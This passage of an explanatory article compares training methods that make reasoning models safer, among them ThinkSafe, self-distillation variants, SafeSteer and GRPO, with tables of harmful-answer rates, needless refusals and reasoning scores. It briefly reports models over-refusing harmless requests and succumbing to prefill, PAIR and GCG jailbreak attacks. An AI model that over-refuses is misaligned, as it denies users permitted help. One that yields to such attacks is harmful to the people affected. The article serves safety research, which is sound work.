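The instruction to refuse produces more safe responses, but it may also change which kinds of safe response the model writes, in which case the target is no longer exactly p⁺. The team proves that ThinkSafe's target is still closer than an outside teacher's if this distortion is smaller than the teacher's extra divergence. They also acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

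Their experiments show why they need the instruction anyway. In one comparison, they sampled five ordinary responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter 3% of the time, while one it handles safely 95% of the time passes 77% of the time. The resulting data contained few of the prompts the model most needed to learn from, and Qwen3-8B became no safer.

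When the team removed the reasoning traces from the refusals, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Training a model to answer some prompts without reasoning can evidently impair its reasoning on others.

### One-seventh of the time

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. They also tested on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which a frozen copy of the model corrects the student's text token by token. Only the copy's prompt includes an instruction to refuse harmful prompts. In the table, the error rate averages harmful answers on three benchmarks and needless refusals on XSTest. The hours include the time spent generating the data.

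| Training | Hours | Error rate (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.7 | 44.0 |
| ThinkSafe with KL term | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| OPSD | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |

ThinkSafe took one-seventh as long to train as GRPO and made the model safer, but lost 1.7 points on reasoning. Adding a KL term, which keeps the model close to its original token probabilities on harmless prompts, recovered nearly all of that loss and took another 24 minutes of training.

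ThinkSafe was faster because it generated one response per prompt before training, while GRPO generated eight each time it trained on a prompt. ThinkSafe's safety advantage is less certain. It was measured on one very small model, and the GRPO reward covered only safety and format, not helpfulness. The team also trained a small set of added parameters (LoRA) with the same settings for each method, which may not have suited GRPO.

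ThinkSafe's results don't seem to depend on using the same guard model to filter its data and to judge harmful answers in the tests. Llama-Guard-3 did both, but filtering with WildGuard instead gave almost the same results.

### Correcting the model's own text

OPSD differs from GRPO in how it learns from a rollout. For a prompt x and a response y that the student wrote, it reduces the sum over positions t of:

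KL(p_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<t))

Here p_S is the student's distribution over the next token, p_T is the teacher's, y_<t is the text so far, and c is the teacher's extra instruction. Some versions swap the two distributions. The student learns, at every point in its own text, what the teacher would have written next. The method doesn't compare rollouts, so one rollout per prompt is enough and unanimous groups are no longer a problem.

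Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a self-distillation method called OPSA in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They argue that ThinkSafe spreads its training too evenly across tokens. In Qwen3-0.6B, the teacher and student disagreed most in the first 10 tokens of a response and at words that begin an agreement to help, such as "Sure". ThinkSafe's imitation training gives these tokens no more weight than any others, while OPSA's distillation has the largest effect where the teacher and student disagree.

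The teacher has to be safer than the student, and that depends on the instruction it is given. The team generated 30 instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They then trained with three of these instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78% across three models. On every model, instructions with higher success rates led to less harmful students. The instruction they chose forbids the teacher from offering a safer alternative or discussing the topic at all, so the student learns to refuse outright rather than give the careful partial answers that safe-completion training rewards.

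The next table compares ThinkSafe with OPSA. Each arrow points from ThinkSafe's result to OPSA's, and all figures are percentages. The safety score is 100 minus the average of three rates of harmful answers and two rates of needless refusals. Reasoning covers mathematics, science and code.

| Model | Safety score | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Reasoning | Reasoning before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
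| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.7 → 88.2 | 19.0 → 15.4 | 14.8 → 6.4 | 44.3 → 48.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.9 → 92.9 | 13.8 → 3.9 | 4.6 → 11.9 | 67.8 → 72.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 → 96.4 | 1.1 → 1.9 | 8.1 → 6.2 | 83.3 → 86.6 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-derived 1.5B | 69.2 → 78.1 | 42.0 → 32.3 | 13.9 → 6.3 | 57.6 → 60.9 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-derived 8B | 90.8 → 93.1 | 10.0 → 8.8 | 8.0 → 4.1 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 73.0 |

OPSA raised the safety score by an average of 4 points and the reasoning score by 3. More than half of the reasoning gain came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval, and the gains on the two mathematics sets averaged 0.9 and 1.5 points. The safety gain was close to zero on Qwen3-8B, where ThinkSafe had already removed most harmful answers.

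ThinkSafe reduced reasoning ability far more in Fu and colleagues' tests than in those of its developers, Lee and colleagues. Qwen3-0.6B lost 7 points instead of 1. The two groups used different benchmarks, but Fu and colleagues also updated all of the model's parameters, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA. The safety tax may therefore depend partly on how much of the model a developer changes, regardless of the training data.

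Against active attackers, OPSA beat ThinkSafe on average success rate in 13 of 20 combinations of model and attack. When attackers prefilled the start of a response, OPSA's Qwen3-1.7B and 8B models resisted every attempt. But against PAIR, which repeatedly revises its requests, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of five models.

### Training on only a few tokens

Distillation does not always save compute. In Lee and colleagues' tests, OPSD took longer than GRPO because the student had to keep generating new text and the teacher had to score every token. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the wasted part of that work in *EOPSA*.

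In the EOPSA experiments, the teacher became less able to steer a response back to safety as the student's unsafe text got longer. DAgger has the same weakness when an expert can't recover from the learner's mistakes. EOPSA therefore limits rollouts to 128 tokens at first. Every 50 steps, it measures how often the teacher can turn the student's partial responses into safe ones, then raises the limit to the longest length at which the rate is at least 75%. With Qwen3-1.7B, the limit rose to 1,024 tokens at step 50.

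EOPSA also trained on only 4 to 7 tokens per response, compared with more than 600 for OPSD. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the disagreement between teacher and student, but most of those tokens reflected differences in style or grammar. To find positions that concern safety, EOPSA uses word lists that a language model helps to compile before training. These positions include points where the student would write "make" and the teacher would write "check".

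With the same amount of data, this cut rollout time by 49% and training time by 28%. Training time fell much less than the number of trained tokens, probably because both models still have to process the whole rollout. EOPSA cut rollout time by 94% and training time by 97% compared with OPSA, but it also used 95% less data.

Training on very few tokens produced most of the safety improvement, even when the tokens were chosen at random, though choosing them well helped. With Qwen3-1.7B and rollouts of 128 tokens, the original model gave 54.4% safe answers. Training on every token raised this to 84.2%, training on a random 2% of tokens raised it to 80.4%, and training on a similar number of tokens from the word lists raised it to 90.0%.

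*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts training in a different way, to 50 vocabulary entries. It finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding this direction to the teacher's activations makes the teacher refuse everything, without an instruction to do so. The method then picks the 50 entries whose probability this change raises most consistently, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The student writes its own responses, and training adjusts its probabilities for those 50 entries at each position.

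This required only 100 harmful prompts, with 8 rollouts each. The attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no loss of general ability, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All four models tested were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the results don't show whether the method protects long reasoning traces. The benchmarks also don't test for over-refusal, which is a concern when the teacher refuses harmless requests too.

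### The substitutes side by side

Liu and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same three models. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers, then needless refusals, then average accuracy on mathematics, science and code.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-derived 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| STAR-1 | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
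| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| OPSD | 83.5 / 6.8 / 60.5 | 94.2 / 4.0 / 73.9 | 75.6 / 5.4 / 66.1 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

Here GRPO was safer than ThinkSafe on every model, by 15 points on the 7B one. Its refusal rate on harmless requests was also 4 to 11 points higher, so some of its lead may come from refusing more readily. Some may also come from using Llama Guard both to reward GRPO's answers to harmful prompts and to score the safety tests. On the other hand, GRPO used groups of only 4 rollouts, which makes unanimous groups more common.

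EOPSA was safer than GRPO on all three models and had better reasoning scores, but many of the differences in reasoning are within the variation between repeated runs, which was often 1 to 3 points on a single benchmark. On the 7B model, EOPSA also refused more harmless requests than GRPO did (14.6% compared with 8.2%).

A test with stronger attacks reversed the order of ThinkSafe and OPSA. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe resisted 91% of attacks on average and OPSA 86%, mainly because OPSA did much worse against GCG. EOPSA resisted 94%. A developer who compared ThinkSafe and OPSA only on ordinary safety tests could pick the one that is easier to attack.

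### Beyond small models

The direct comparisons with GRPO only cover models with up to 7 billion parameters. ThinkSafe and EOPSA both include experiments on larger Qwen3 models, but neither trained those models with GRPO.

ThinkSafe cut the combined error rate from 17.4% to 3.0% on the 14B model and from 19.7% to 5.6% on the 32B model, and reasoning scores changed by less than half a point. EOPSA raised the share of safe answers from 79.6% to 99.2% on the 14B model and from 74.0% to 99.7% on the 32B model. Reasoning scores changed by about half a point or less, but needless refusals rose from under 2% to about 7% on both models.

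These results make it unlikely that the substitutes work only on small models. They don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary at this scale, because the tests leave little room above 99% for another method to do better. Harder attacks would be a better test of whether it still helps.

The substitutes also rely on knowledge the model already has. ThinkSafe and OPSA need a model that can recognise harm and refuse well when told to. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without earlier safety training may lack this ability and might first need an outside teacher or reinforcement learning. Refreshing the teacher during training can ease this limit, but it can also weaken reasoning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the OPSD teacher with the current student every 100 steps, safe answers on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but reasoning fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

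In OpenAI's ablation on a reduced o1-mini, reinforcement learning improved on an SFT stage that resembles ThinkSafe, which is one reason to think it can still add something. But that improvement took extra safety training, and the same amount of extra imitation training might have helped more. A fair test on a large model would give both methods the same number of accelerator hours, including time spent generating and grading text, and let the imitation method refresh its data as the model improves.
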